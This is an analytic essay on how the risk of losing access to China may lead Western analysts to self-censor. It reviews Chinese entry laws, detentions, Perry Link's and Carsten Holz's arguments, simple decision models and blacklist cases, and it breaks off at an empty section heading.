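# Access dependence and self-censorship among Western analysts of Chinese policy

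## What access to China means and how it can be withdrawn

Much of what foreign governments, companies and newspapers know about Chinese politics comes from specialists who live outside China and travel there to work. They depend partly on the Chinese state, which decides who enters the country, who reads in its archives and which institutions may host a foreign visitor. Officials can withdraw all of this access without giving a reason. China specialists have argued for decades over whether the risk of losing access leads them to soften what they publish. *Self-Censorship Among China Hands* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarised the charge that many American specialists adjust their research and conclusions, and keep quiet on sensitive issues, to stay in good standing in China. Others in the field flatly reject the charge.

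### The analysts and what they need

Academic historians need archives, while political scientists may need interviews with local officials, permission to run a survey, or government statistics. Both often need a Chinese university to write the invitation letter for a visa. Think-tank researchers make shorter visits and rely more on meetings with officials and their advisers. Some of these meetings are Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from two countries meet without officially representing their governments. Foreign correspondents live in China on press visas that come up for renewal. Researchers on Chinese AI policy can read laws, technical standards and scientific papers without visiting China. They also want to talk to people inside the ministries and laboratories to learn how seriously Chinese officials and companies take frontier AI risk (the risk of very large harm from the most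 capable AI systems, including loss of human control over them).

Access is the permission and practical ability to enter China, read its archives, interview people, attend meetings and work with Chinese partners. Access dependence means that an analyst's or organisation's work would lose much of its value without that access. The degree varies greatly. A consultant who sells clients an account of private conversations in Beijing could not continue if denied every visa, whereas a scholar of classical philosophy who works from printed texts could keep publishing.

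### How access opened and narrowed

In the early 1970s hardly any Western scholar could do research on the mainland. At an event described in the US-China Education Trust's *Doing Social Science Fieldwork in China*, the historian William Kirby recalled studying the country from Hong Kong and Taiwan early in his career, before the archives opened to foreigners on an unprecedented scale in the 1980s and 1990s. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change for Japan, which normalised relations with China in 1972. Japanese scholars did long fieldwork in the 1980s and 1990s, and joint projects with Chinese universities became indispensable to Japanese research on China. Access dependence grew out of this opening, as scholars who had once inferred Chinese politics from newspapers built their methods and careers around being in China.

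Accounts differ on when access began to narrow. Ito and colleagues point to 2004, when China introduced rules on surveys with foreign involvement. Historians first reported trouble in the archives around 2010, according to Times Higher Education's *A window from afar* (2023), and Swissinfo dates restrictions at the Foreign Ministry Archive and others to 2014 onwards. Yet the US-China Education Trust's *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026) treats the 2000s and early 2010s as years of rapid expansion. These accounts can be consistent, because a field can gain exchange programmes while it loses access to archives. Japanese scholars also had to work amid a worsening quarrel between the Chinese and Japanese governments over wartime history and disputed islands.

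Research travel to China stopped in 2020. In *Researching China in Hard Times* (2024), the Princeton political scientist Rory Truex recounts how quarantine rules and the zero-COVID policy kept most researchers out through 2022. Early reports after that, he wrote, suggested that research was possible but not easy. A researcher's Western affiliation could lead people to decline interviews, and those who agreed said less than they would have a decade before. Official statistics and Chinese academic journals were becoming harder to reach from abroad. "We no longer know where the boundaries are," he wrote. He called these reports anecdotal. Ito and colleagues cite him for the stronger claim that sustained fieldwork has become nearly impossible, but his advice assumes that some of it continues. He argues that journal reviewers should accept a couple of dozen interviews with officials where a dissertation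 might once have had a hundred, and that authors should discuss the constraints openly in their papers.

Getting into China had become easier by August 2026, when the US-China Education Trust updated its guide. Since 2023 Chinese consulates have accepted walk-in visa applications from Americans, cut fees and continued to issue ten-year visas. The Trust favours exchange, though it took guidance on the text from the State Department and the FBI. But it finds the academic environment more restrictive than in the past, particularly on political, military and national security topics.

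Figures for research trips are scarce, and flight numbers are only a rough guide to them. *Clouded Vision*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay from about 2025, reports 89 nonstop flights a week between the United States and China, down from 340 before the pandemic. Chinese refusals explain only part of the fall in academic travel. The essay describes its author's attempt to recruit five people for a delegation to a health forum in China, with the hosts paying. Two never answered, and the other three showed interest but declined within days.

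### How officials refuse access

The *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in Refworld's English text, requires visa officers to refuse anyone who may endanger national security or interests, and allows them to refuse anyone else they think should not have a visa. Border officers can turn away a visa holder on the same security ground. Neither has to give reasons, so a scholar who is refused, or hears nothing for months, cannot tell whether the cause was a book, a badly completed form or a quarrel between governments. A visa that arrives after a conference has ended has the same effect as a refusal. A refusal that lasts for years amounts to blacklisting, which the authorities often neither announce nor explain.

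Since 15 September 2026, a foreigner who makes a false statement in a visa application can receive an entry ban of one to five years, according to Sinocism's translation of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The usual penalty before was the loss of that application, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation*. The visa form asks in detail about work, education and travel. A researcher who writes "tourism" and then conducts interviews gives officials a reason for a long ban that, on its face, has nothing to do with the researcher's opinions. Under the same rules, once the government has put a foreigner on a countermeasures list, visa and immigration officers carry out any entry ban that follows. The government usually announces sanctions, unlike most refusals.

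Inside China, an analyst can lose access piece by piece. An archive may be open in one city and closed in another, and the US-China Education Trust warns that this can change without clear explanation. Interviewees may cancel, and the Council on Foreign Relations essay attributes their reluctance to fear of official scrutiny, anti-American feeling or both, so the state is not always responsible. Officials may invite a researcher "to tea", a euphemism for questioning, or visit a Chinese colleague instead. Pressure applied through colleagues, friends or family is called relational repression. Hosts are exposed to it because whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its truth and, under the September rules, must help officials verify it. Greitens and Truex surveyed more than 500 scholars for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020) and judged repressive experiences as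 a whole "rare but real".

Detention is the gravest of these measures. Ito and colleagues refer to a number of scholars at Japanese institutions who disappeared or were detained while visiting China between 2013 and 2024. The latest American case began on 3 June 2026, when the authorities detained Min Zin, a Myanmar-born US citizen and doctoral candidate at Berkeley, as he landed in Kunming. Sources in NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026) said that a Chinese academic institution had invited him. Wu's *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China* (2026) reported that he had visited China several times before, and that his think tank held regular exchanges with Chinese ones and published on subjects such as Myanmar's rare earth exports to China.

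The foreign ministry said Min Zin was suspected of espionage and endangering national security. In early December his wife learned that the authorities had moved him to a criminal detention centre, which suggests he will be prosecuted. Ya Libnan's *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention facility* (2026) describes the charges as still unclear. His invitation and record of friendly exchange evidently did not protect him. It is unclear from the reports whether his writing played any part.

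Foreign researchers' worries about detention centre on China's revised counter-espionage law, which took effect on 1 July 2023. In China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), espionage includes stealing, spying out or illegally supplying state secrets, intelligence, and any papers, data or objects "related to national security or interests". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that the law does not define these terms and could create legal risks for journalists, academics and researchers. The Ministry of State Security replied, in Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations* (2023), that the law targets a very small number of criminal acts. Even if enforcement is that narrow, the wording is loose enough that it might cover an interview transcript, and a cautious researcher can judge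 the risk of a trip only from that wording.

Exit bans, which stop a person from leaving China, drew much of the attention when the September rules took effect, as in Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). The new technology-security ban applies only to Chinese citizens who break export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) adds that officials may not impose it solely because of someone's job or employer. Officials can still stop foreigners from leaving on grounds in the 2012 law, including suspicion of a crime, an unsettled civil case and unpaid wages. They must explain a ban in writing unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, which are the cases an analyst would worry about. The US-China Education Trust considers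 exit bans on academics rare.

For analysts who study AI, the restrictions on Chinese citizens may matter more than those on foreigners. Beijing had already reportedly kept senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). If those engineers cannot travel to London or San Francisco, a foreigner who wants to meet them needs a Chinese visa.

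### Self-censorship and what resembles it

Self-censorship means withholding or softening a view or finding for fear of punishment by the Chinese authorities, without an order to do so. The definition depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely see, and critics have often failed to distinguish between several motives. A *Washington Post* editorial of September 2018 complained that leading American experts on China often stay silent. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations quoted the editorial and summarised the causes it gave as fear of visa denials, concern about upsetting university administrators, and worry that Chinese colleagues would be harmed.

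Of these, only the fear about visas clearly fits the definition. Worry about colleagues leads to source protection, which means leaving something out so that people in China do not suffer for it. A political scientist who removes the name of a county from an article may be shielding an official who talked. To a reader, this omission looks the same as one made by an author anxious about the next visa, and an author may well have both reasons.

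A researcher doing fieldwork in a county office might ask about "social stability" when the real interest is protests, and let an official's slogan pass without comment. This tact is self-censorship only if it carries over into what the researcher later publishes. The US-China Education Trust notes that what foreign faculty teach to audiences in China is likely to attract more scrutiny than English-language work for readers abroad. This gives the same person a reason to speak differently in the two settings.

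Public silence is self-censorship when a specialist has a view, would otherwise give it, and holds back out of fear. A specialist on rural finance who declines to discuss Xinjiang on television may know little about it. Abandoned topics are even harder to classify. One historian may change subject because an archive has closed, while another may do so for fear of losing access to an archive that is still open. The second historian never writes the book, so critics have no softened passages to find.

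Truex says it is a false narrative that scholars across the field soften what they say to keep their visas, and he thinks the accusation has done tremendous damage. He is defending his own profession, but he also helped run the first survey to quantify the issue. Because he objects to a claim about the whole field, he could be right even if some scholars have softened what they say.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

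A critic who starts from Chinese pressure and concludes that Western readers have a false picture of China has to establish five things:

1. Pressure on foreign analysts exists.
2. Analysts perceive it.
3. They change their behaviour because of it.
4. Their published judgments soften, meaning that their conclusions become more favourable to the Chinese government than their own views or the evidence support.
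5. Those judgments mislead readers.

Evidence that China restricts access does not prove that analysts censor themselves, though writers on the subject often treat it as if it did. Swissinfo moves in one sentence from scarce data and biased fieldwork to self-censorship among academics. The Council on Foreign Relations essay asserts that restrictions foster self-censorship in specialists' publications but gives no example of a publication that changed.

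Pressure on an analyst's access to China does not always soften the analyst's conclusions or mislead readers. An analyst may attribute a visa refusal to paperwork and perceive no pressure. One who does perceive it may respond by writing more bluntly, or may start travelling with an empty laptop without changing any conclusions. A scholar who moves from ethnic policy to municipal budgets may still judge the budgets as harshly as they deserve. Softening is also hard to detect, because a critic must compare the published text with the author's private opinion or with independent evidence about the same facts. A softened judgment does little harm to readers who discount it or have better sources.

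Readers can also get a false picture when nobody has censored anything, because Chinese hosts choose which village, factory or laboratory a visitor sees. An analyst who assumes these sites are typical and reports on them candidly can mislead readers as badly as one who self-censors out of fear.

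## How the threat of losing access could change what analysts write

The best-known account of how pressure from Beijing changes what people write is "The Anaconda in the Chandelier," an essay by Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature. It appeared in *Scholars under Siege?* (Link, Madsen and colleagues, 2002), a report from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. China had recently arrested several scholars with Western ties, including the sociologists Gao Zhan, who lived in the United States, and Li Shaomin, a US citizen. Link thought the arrests did less damage to scholarship than the caution they produced in everyone else.

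Perry Link compared Chinese censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. The snake hardly ever moves, and the authorities never explain what is forbidden, so people decide for themselves how to stay out of trouble. Soviet censors, by contrast, had handbooks of forbidden phrases and a large bureaucracy to enforce them. Link described the fear that Chinese censorship produces as a dull wariness that people get used to and stop noticing, and he had recognized it in himself.

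### Why vague rules deter

Link listed four advantages that a censor gains from vagueness. A vague accusation frightens more people, since anyone whose work resembles Gao Zhan's can imagine being next, whereas a precise charge would reassure most of them. It also makes each person cautious about more things, because nobody can tell which part of Gao's conduct was the offence. Vagueness helps interrogators get information, because a prisoner who has to guess why he was arrested may confess to something the police had not known. When Li Shaomin asked why he was under arrest, his captors answered that he knew the reason himself. Vagueness also lets officials choose their targets. Many researchers collect "internal" documents, which are often easy to get, so an official who dislikes a researcher for some other reason can invoke the rule against collecting them.

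Most of the essay concerns Chinese writers, but Link thought foreigners responded in the same way. His main example is from 1999, when the spiritual movement Falun Gong first drew wide attention and the Chinese government set out to suppress it. A leading scholar declined a major American news organisation's invitation to discuss the movement on television because he did not want to lose access to fieldwork in China. In the *New York Review of Books* version of the essay, Link added that nobody had made any specific threat to the scholar.

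This is self-censorship in the strict sense, but the scholar gave up only an interview, and Link did not suggest that he changed anything in his research. Readers cannot check the story because Link withheld the scholar's name. Link (2013) told a very similar story in *The Long Shadow of Chinese Blacklists on American Academe*, but there the scholar is a woman and the programme is the PBS NewsHour. Two people may have made the same choice, or Link may have changed details to protect a friend.

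Link did not claim the effect on Western opinion was overwhelming. In 2002 he thought Chinese censorship distorted American views of China less than it distorted Chinese views of the United States. In a 2025 interview with The Wire China he said the anaconda now works more inside China than outside it.

### An author's calculation

Whether analysts publish a critical passage can depend on how much they think it endangers their access to China. Suppose the passage is worth 3 to an analyst, counting reputation, usefulness to readers and the satisfaction of saying what is true, while losing access would be a loss of 40. If the analyst thinks the passage adds a 2% risk of losing access, the expected loss is 0.8 and the analyst publishes. If the analyst puts the risk at 10%, the expected loss is 4 and the analyst withholds the passage. The decision changes at a risk of 7.5%. Officials can therefore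 suppress the passage without punishing anyone more often, provided that analysts come to believe punishment is more likely.

Most authors can also make the point more gently. Suppose a euphemistic version is worth only 2 but carries a 2% risk, compared with 10% for the blunt version. Its expected loss is 0.8, which leaves a net gain of 1.2, so the author prefers it to both silence and plain speech. Link's examples of such wording include "cross-strait relations" for discussions of Taiwan independence and "incident" for the Tiananmen massacre of June 1989.

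Losing access also harms some analysts more than others. In an interview with the Taipei Times (2012), Link said young scholars had understandable reasons for caution, because someone who cannot do fieldwork may write a weaker dissertation and fail to get a job. If the harm to a doctoral student is 200, a 2% risk of losing access is enough to make the student withhold something a professor would publish. Link also thought some scholars were more cautious than necessary.

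After a ban, the author has no access left to lose by including the passage, and so publishes it. Link, whom China has refused visas since 1996, described this effect in *Life On a Blacklist* (2025) with a Chinese farmers' proverb: "dead pigs aren't afraid of hot water". In 2015 the Dalai Lama's office wanted to arrange a small meeting with American China scholars. The scholars were keen to attend, but whoever hosted it risked being blacklisted. Link agreed to be the official host because he was already on the blacklist.

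However, the expected loss from publishing the passage is zero only for banned authors who have given up on returning. Link notes that some Americans have got off blacklists, with or without concessions. If a banned author thinks that omitting the passage would raise the chance of readmission by ten percentage points, and access is still worth 40, the expected loss from publishing it is again 4.

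### Stories, colleagues and relatives

Few analysts can judge from experience whether a risk is 2% or 10%, so they rely on what has happened to other people. Stern and Hassid (2012) studied a similar problem in *Amplifying Silence*, asking what keeps Chinese journalists and lawyers in line when imprisonment, violence and administrative punishment reach far fewer than 1% of them. Part of their answer is "control parables", cautionary tales about colleagues who went too far. People tell these stories to explain why an action is dangerous, but they are usually guessing at the reason.

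Western China scholars tell such tales too, and an unexplained ban can lead to many of them. Link's friends had several theories about why China had excluded him, each implying something different to avoid. In the late 1990s a Princeton doctoral student wanted to write his dissertation on Chinese democracy, but he picked another subject after his advisers warned that he might lose his access. An undergraduate turned down a summer internship at Human Rights Watch after hearing about the blacklist, even though Link assured her that an internship would not put her on it. Link does not mention any contact with a Chinese official in either case.

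Exaggerated fears of losing access are slow to fade because a scholar who withholds a passage never finds out whether publishing it would have been harmless, and colleagues do not tell each other about critical articles that had no consequences.

Publicity may not reduce self-censorship. In a 2002 essay, Link urged the American government to expose it, arguing that it thrives when hidden. He was less sure a year later in a revised version, *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*. *The New York Times* had run a friendly article about a Chinese language programme he directed, which ended by mentioning that China barred him for criticising its government. He was pleased at first, thinking this would embarrass Beijing. Then he realised that security officials might also be pleased, because a credible newspaper had told its readers what happens to critics. Figures on how often China punishes foreign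 scholars might calm people who overestimate the danger, but one vivid case probably adds to their fear.

Chinese officials can also punish someone other than the author. The term "relational repression" comes from research on protest inside China. *Relational Repression in China* (Deng and O'Brien, 2013) describes how local officials look into protesters' social ties and assemble a team of relatives, friends and fellow townspeople to talk the protesters into giving up. Officials may suspend the salaries of team members who fail, remove them from their posts or prosecute them. *Preventing Protest One Person at a Time* (O'Brien and Deng) adds that the people who apply the pressure often work for the government or receive benefits from it, which gives them their own reasons to cooperate.

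Police can put pressure on a foreign analyst by visiting a cousin or the professor who wrote the invitation letter. The analyst then has to consider harm to someone else. Tenure and a foreign passport do not reduce the harm to a colleague in Wuhan, and neither does a ban on the analyst. Link knew a prominent critic of the Chinese government, living in the West, who went home under a pseudonym to visit her sick mother. Over tea, the police let her know that they knew who she was. After returning to the West, she kept obeying the rules they had given her because they had threatened her relatives.

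Link had heard about a dozen such stories from his friends. Kang Zhengguo, a Chinese teacher at Yale, put the number of people whom the police had warned in this way at "hundreds and thousands", an estimate that Link could not confirm. Analysts with family in China are easier to pressure this way than those without. Someone who leaves out a passage to protect a relative is practising source protection, or something close to it, and the officials who make the threat rely on that concern for relatives.

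An analyst's employer may also have more to lose than the analyst. In the version on ChinaFile, Link describes an investment analyst whose report on a large Chinese state oil company struck Chinese officials as too negative. They demanded an apology, and two executives of the firm flew to Beijing to deliver it, taking the unhappy analyst with them. An analyst willing to risk a visa may work for managers who are thinking about the firm's whole business in China. Those managers can cut a critical passage or make it clear that they would rather not see another.

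### Careers, co-authors and data

In *Have China Scholars All Been Bought?* (2007), Carsten Holz, an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, accused academics who study China, himself included, of habitually pleasing the Communist Party, often without being aware of it. He attributed some of this to fear, and thought Hong Kong academics had taken the arrest of Li Shaomin, who taught there, as a signal. But most of the pressures he described come from the ordinary demands of building a career.

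A Westerner who has spent years learning Chinese cannot apply that work to another country. Some scholars also have relatives in China or own apartments there. A foreign economist needs Chinese co-authors to run a survey, and they keep the questions within what the Party accepts. Officials hold back much of the most useful data and publish figures that suit them. These pressures affect which questions researchers choose, before there is any finding to suppress. An economist may explain a state-owned company's profits by ordinary economic factors and ignore how the Party helps choose its managers, because nobody in the company will discuss it. Holz thought determined researchers could do better. He had found a 2006 circular from Shaanxi province that required the Party cell in every state-owned enterprise to take part in all major decisions.

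Holz also objected to the field's vocabulary. Scholars write about the Chinese "government" although, by his figures, more than 95% of its leading officials are Party members and the Party makes the key decisions. He complained that scholars wrote "Tiananmen massacre" in 1989 but later switched to "Tiananmen incident", in line with the Party's usage. He thought a dictionary definition of "mafia" described the Party well.

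Much of what Holz described falls outside self-censorship, which requires fear of punishment. Economists also assume competitive markets when they write about countries such as Belgium, where they have no reason to fear losing access. A researcher who takes up a question because data exist for it may be doing sensible work or may be drifting towards subjects that suit the Party, and Holz offered no way to tell which.

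His colleagues objected, mostly on an email discussion list, and Holz (2007) published their criticisms with his replies that July. Holz had claimed that textbooks fail to explain how the Party appoints officials. One critic replied that every textbook they had used explained it, one in what students called "excruciating detail". Holz conceded that textbooks describe the structure of the government and much of its connection to the Party. He wrote that his real complaint was that they do not explain what the system means for people's lives or compare it with Western ideas of parties and parliaments, which is a considerable retreat from his original claim. A textbook that accurately describes one-party control and lets students judge it does not omit facts, and Holz did not show that fear explains the neutral tone.

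Another critic said that Holz had painted the field "with far too broad a negative brush", since foreign academics had published brutally frank work and still visited China regularly. Holz replied that all social science generalises, and that he would be glad of exceptions. The critic also objected to Holz's statement that scholars ignore how many of China's richest people are children of senior officials, saying that he had never heard of the figures, rather than ignored them. Holz gave his source as a Hong Kong newspaper article. He said that "we" in that passage meant himself and everyone who wrote the studies of Chinese inequality he had read, probably about twenty. Those studies are a fair sample of one literature, but they cannot support a charge against historians or political scientists.

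Holz's argument about surveys was stronger. A critic explained that when Chinese partners refuse a question about Party membership, foreign researchers push until they can get no further and then back off, because they would rather do the survey than not. Often they can still ask whether someone belongs to "any political party", which nearly always means the Communist Party. Holz agreed that researchers back off, and said that they then forget to consider what they may be missing. Someone who got rich through Party connections may not admit to being a member. If enough such people keep quiet, the published survey will wrongly suggest that membership makes no difference to success, an error that favours the Party even though nobody suppressed a result.

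A fourth comment blamed academic journals for rewarding the number of articles when they could reward good questions. Holz answered that it still depended on individual scholars. He added that the questions people ask in any field depend on their time and place, and that China is probably a severe case because the constraints there are severe.

### What hosts choose to show

Holz had once depended on his hosts himself. For a field study that he never finished, a local Party committee provided him with a car, a Party official and a local government official, who took him to managers of local enterprises. He wrote that the managers presumably gave all the right answers. His hosts were friendly throughout, and he ended up working within their assumptions.

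This is host-selected information. Holz realised what was happening, but for a visitor who does not, the usual remedies for self-censorship are no help. Tenure and courage do not reveal the factories left off the itinerary. The visitor's stated conclusion also matches their private opinion, so a critic who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

Analysts can limit the damage by choosing some sites themselves, returning without notice, or checking what they heard against documents, though hosts may not let them move freely enough to do the first two. An analyst who sees only what is on the arranged tour can at least say so in print and avoid treating one factory as typical of a province.

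### What a reader should believe

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese AI safety effort is serious. A candid analyst judges such efforts correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they are serious. Out of 100 such efforts, 50 are serious, and the analyst reports favourably on 40 of those. The analyst also mistakenly reports favourably on 10 of the 50 that are not serious. Since 40 of these 50 favourable reports are correct, a favourable report should raise the reader's estimate that the effort is serious from 50% to 80%.

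Now suppose that analysts report half of their unfavourable findings as favourable. Of the 50 unfavourable findings, 10 were about serious efforts and 40 were about the others. Reporting half of each group as favourable gives 75 favourable reports, 45 of them about serious efforts. A favourable report now raises belief that an effort is serious only to 60%. An unfavourable report still lowers it to 20%, because the 25 that remain contain the same proportion of mistakes as before.

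| What analysts do with unfavourable findings | Favourable reports per 100 | Unfavourable reports per 100 | Belief after a favourable report | Belief after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish them all | 50 | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Report half as favourable | 75 | 25 | 60% | 20% |
| Leave half unpublished | 50 | 25 | 80% | 20% |

If readers have reason to think that access-dependent analysts soften their findings, they should discount good news from those analysts but not bad news. A reader who does not know about the softening might be 80% confident in good news that warrants only 60%. An unfounded accusation of self-censorship can mislead the public just as much, because readers who believe it might be only 60% confident in good news that warrants 80%.

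Leaving findings unpublished has a subtler effect. Each favourable report is as reliable as it would be from a candid analyst, so checking reports one by one would turn up nothing unusual. But twice as many published reports are favourable as unfavourable, even though the analysts' findings were evenly split. A reader could in principle learn from an analyst's silence, since only 20% of the unpublished findings concern serious efforts, but would have to know who had investigated and published nothing.

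Hosts who choose what analysts see can produce the same figures as analysts who soften their findings. If skilful hosts lead analysts to favourable findings in half the cases where they would otherwise have reached unfavourable ones, a favourable report is again correct only 60% of the time, even though every analyst has written exactly what they believe.

### What the argument predicts

If fear of losing access softens what analysts write, those with no access left to lose should write more harshly. Comparing banned analysts with the rest would prove little, because China tends to ban people who already criticise it. Before he was banned in 1996, Link had written about censorship and repression, translated dissident writers and joined human rights groups. Comparing one person's writing on the same subject before and after a ban would be better, but a ban could also make the writing harsher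 by angering the analyst or by cutting off conversations with officials who would have put the other side. Retirement might be a cleaner test, because a scholar who has finished with fieldwork has much less to lose and no new grievance. If fear had softened the scholar's writing, it should become harsher after retirement.

The calculation also implies that analysts leave things out more often than they write something false. An author who publishes something untrue risks their reputation at home, since any colleague with the right document can expose the error. There is no published record to check when a scholar declines an interview. Nearly all the behaviour that Link and Holz describe is omission or softening, such as staying silent, choosing a safer topic or using a milder word. A critic would therefore learn more by asking which subjects doctoral students have dropped than by searching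 published books for falsehoods.

Analysts are likely to soften their writing most near the political red lines, such as Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, Falun Gong and the killings of 1989, where they think the risk of losing access is highest. They have some reason to think so. Quartz's *A new study shows the growing perils for academics researching China* reports that scholars of ethnicity, religion and human rights have more visa trouble than others, especially if they work on Xinjiang. Holz's argument implies a wider pattern, because economists depend on Chinese co-authors and official statistics even for subjects that aren't politically sensitive. If judgments of grain prices or company profits favour Beijing as much as those of Xinjiang do, dependence on Chinese data and hosts is a more likely cause than fear.

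Public commentary would probably be softer than specialist writing or private talk, because officials are more likely to notice it. Link and Holz disagree about whether the softer language changes what specialists themselves think. Link's 2025 essay describes the euphemisms as a professional code that does little to distort specialists' own understanding. He sees the harm in using the code in front of students or the public, who may conclude that a massacre was only an incident. Holz believed that the Party's language had shaped how scholars think. If Link is right, what specialists say in private should differ from what they say in public. On Holz's view the difference would be small, because their private opinions have shifted too.

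According to Link's account on ChinaFile, Gordon Chang, a lawyer who spent years introducing American businesses to China, noticed that business people talked privately about corruption, bad loans and labour unrest but published analyses that were "bland, uninformative, and generally too optimistic". Chang gave up his practice and wrote *The Coming Collapse of China*, but the collapse has not happened. An author with nothing to lose may be more candid than other analysts but less accurate.

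### Where the argument could fail

Authors have reason to cut a passage only if they believe that it raises their risk of being refused access. If an author faces a 10% chance of refusal whatever he or she writes, cutting the passage does not reduce the risk. Vague threats therefore have a limited effect on what authors write. Link mentions a young professor who cancelled a research trip in the summer of 2001, although she worked on the Tang dynasty, which fell in 907. She did not expect her topic to cause trouble, but she had no idea what would. That kind of uncertainty gives a scholar a reason to stay at home, but not to change any particular sentence. In his interview with The Wire China, Link said that the authorities want the threat to be clear but its boundaries vague.

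The risk may also be too small to matter. In the survey by Greitens and Truex, about 5% of scholars reported any difficulty in getting a visa. The risk from a single passage must usually be far lower, and so below the 7.5% at which the author in the example self-censors. A well-informed author with the same stakes would publish. For the argument to hold, authors must overestimate the danger or stand to lose much more than 40. However, punishment would also be rare if most people were already avoiding whatever provokes it.

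A critical passage can also be worth more than 3 to its author. Original findings advance careers, and some scholars regard candour as a duty. Link thinks tenured professors owe it to the society that gives them the job. If the passage is worth 5, the author publishes even at a 10% risk. Pressure can also make scholars more critical. Several scholars in the same survey thought that repression had made research more negative about the Communist Party, according to The College Fix's *China scholars agree self-censorship is a problem in the China field*. If they are right, readers who routinely discount favourable reports on China would be correcting in the wrong direction.

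## Analysts who were banned, sanctioned or pressed to stop

Perry Link landed in Beijing with a visa on the evening of 8 July 1996. About an hour later, a border official told him he was not welcome in the country. When Link asked what the problem was, the official silently pointed at the ceiling. Four plainclothes policemen kept him in a hotel overnight and put him on a plane to Newark the next morning. Link therefore dates his exclusion to 1996, whereas Bloomberg News' *China bars 13 U-S scholars who spoke against the regime* (2011) reported he had been unable to enter since 1995. Both dates can be right, because his last successful visit was in 1995.

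Link thinks China most likely banned him because, the day after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, he gave the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi and his wife a ride to the US embassy, where they took refuge for 13 months. Yet China let Link in six times between then and 1996. He guesses that officials waited because he had run the Beijing office of the US National Academy of Sciences, which they did not want to offend. Some of his friends suspected a different cause, also unrelated to anything he published. In 1994 he had agreed to chair a Princeton organisation that housed refugees from the crackdown.

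In December 2002 Link wrote to the Chinese premier, Zhu Rongji, asking to come back and work on a language programme. An intermediary later told him by telephone that Zhu favoured admitting him if he really was a scholar and that the foreign ministry had no objection, but that the Ministry of State Security refused to admit "Link and the 17 others". This account is second-hand, though a later episode is consistent with it. In 2013 an embassy official invited Link to a forum in Beijing hosted by the Ministry of Culture and offered to fill in parts of his visa form, but withdrew the invitation on the day Link posted his passport. Hiatt (2013) told the story in the *Washington Post* that month. Analysts who get on well with Chinese diplomats may still be unwelcome to security officials they never meet.

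The intermediary was the Chinese official who, under the pseudonym Zhang Liang, had smuggled out the documents published in 2001 as *The Tiananmen Papers*. Link edited the English version with Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia. According to PEN America's *China Denies Entry to an American Scholar Who Spoke Up*, neither Link nor Nathan can get a visa, and Orville Schell, who also worked on the book, can get one only for brief visits. Link's ban began five years before the book was published, so the book cannot explain it. The restrictions on Nathan and Schell are better evidence that Beijing punished people for working on the book, though no official seems to have said so. Columbia's president raised Nathan's case with Chinese officials, who promised to "think about it".

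### The contributors to a book on Xinjiang

China's broadest action against academic authors followed *Xinjiang: China's Muslim Borderland* (2004), a survey of the region's history, economy, ecology and public health. Frederick Starr of Johns Hopkins University edited it, and 13 of its 15 other authors were American. China first refused one of them, Calla Wiemer, a visa in October 2003, before the book came out. She said a Chinese translation was already circulating, according to History News Network's *Scholars say China denies them visas after publishing book*.

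The other contributors found out gradually. Dru Gladney, an anthropologist, had a refusal stamp in his passport for more than a year before a fellow contributor pointed it out. In *How China Says No*, Gladney (2011) recalls that when he asked a consular clerk for the reason, the clerk answered, "You should know."

The fullest explanation comes from the Georgetown historian James Millward, who co-wrote two of the chapters. In *Being Blacklisted by China, And What Can Be Learned from It* (2011), he argues that how officials learned of the book mattered more than its contents. Starr, who was not a China specialist, had told the Chinese embassy about the project at the start and later gave a draft to a scholar in China. Several Chinese sources told Millward that a Chinese academic had then denounced the book to the security services as separatist. The Xinjiang Academy of Social Sciences produced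 a secret translation, with a preface claiming that the book gave America a theoretical basis for one day dismembering China. The preface's writer told Bloomberg "I don't really want to say" when asked why China had barred the contributors.

Millward has good evidence for his view. Everyone connected with the book had trouble, whatever their chapter was about, and so did one scholar whom the introduction merely mentioned. Linda Benson, who wrote on minority education, could not get a visa for a conference on the history of Christianity. If Millward is right, an author could have avoided the ban by declining to contribute, but not by softening a chapter. Gladney doubts that anyone will ever fully understand the decision.

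The contributors also disagree about how some of them got back into China. Millward and Justin Rudelson, then at Dartmouth, each wrote to the Chinese embassy or ambassador and said he did not support independence for Xinjiang. Both say this was their real opinion. Gardner Bovingdon of Indiana University regarded such letters as self-criticism in the Chinese Communist tradition and would not write one. Bloomberg's report gives the impression that the letters got them visas. Millward rejects this, pointing out that he got a visa in 2007 but was refused again in 2008 and 2009. He credits the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which had told the Chinese foreign ministry that its delegation would not travel without him.

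Gladney got three visas without writing a letter, the first with help from a journalist who had been at elementary school with the Chinese ambassador. When an official asked his opinion of the Uyghurs, Gladney said, as he had in a public lecture the night before, that China should release the imprisoned Uyghur businesswoman Rebiya Kadeer. He still received the visa, along with requests to avoid the media, stay out of Xinjiang and be "objective". Officials also twice warned Robert Barnett, a Tibet specialist at Columbia, to "lean more in China's direction". After he ignored them, he ran into obstacles when he applied for visas in 2008 and 2009. Explicit requests like these are rare in the published cases.

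By 2011 Millward was advising colleagues to publish in English-language academic journals without worrying about visas. He knew of no other case in which China had refused a Western academic over such work, and he thought media comment and advocacy were riskier. Elliot Sperling's case supports this distinction. Sperling, another Tibet specialist, lectured on Tibet around Beijing in 2011 as a visiting scholar at Peking University, but China later refused him entry after he spoke up for a Uyghur colleague.

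### Detentions and announced sanctions

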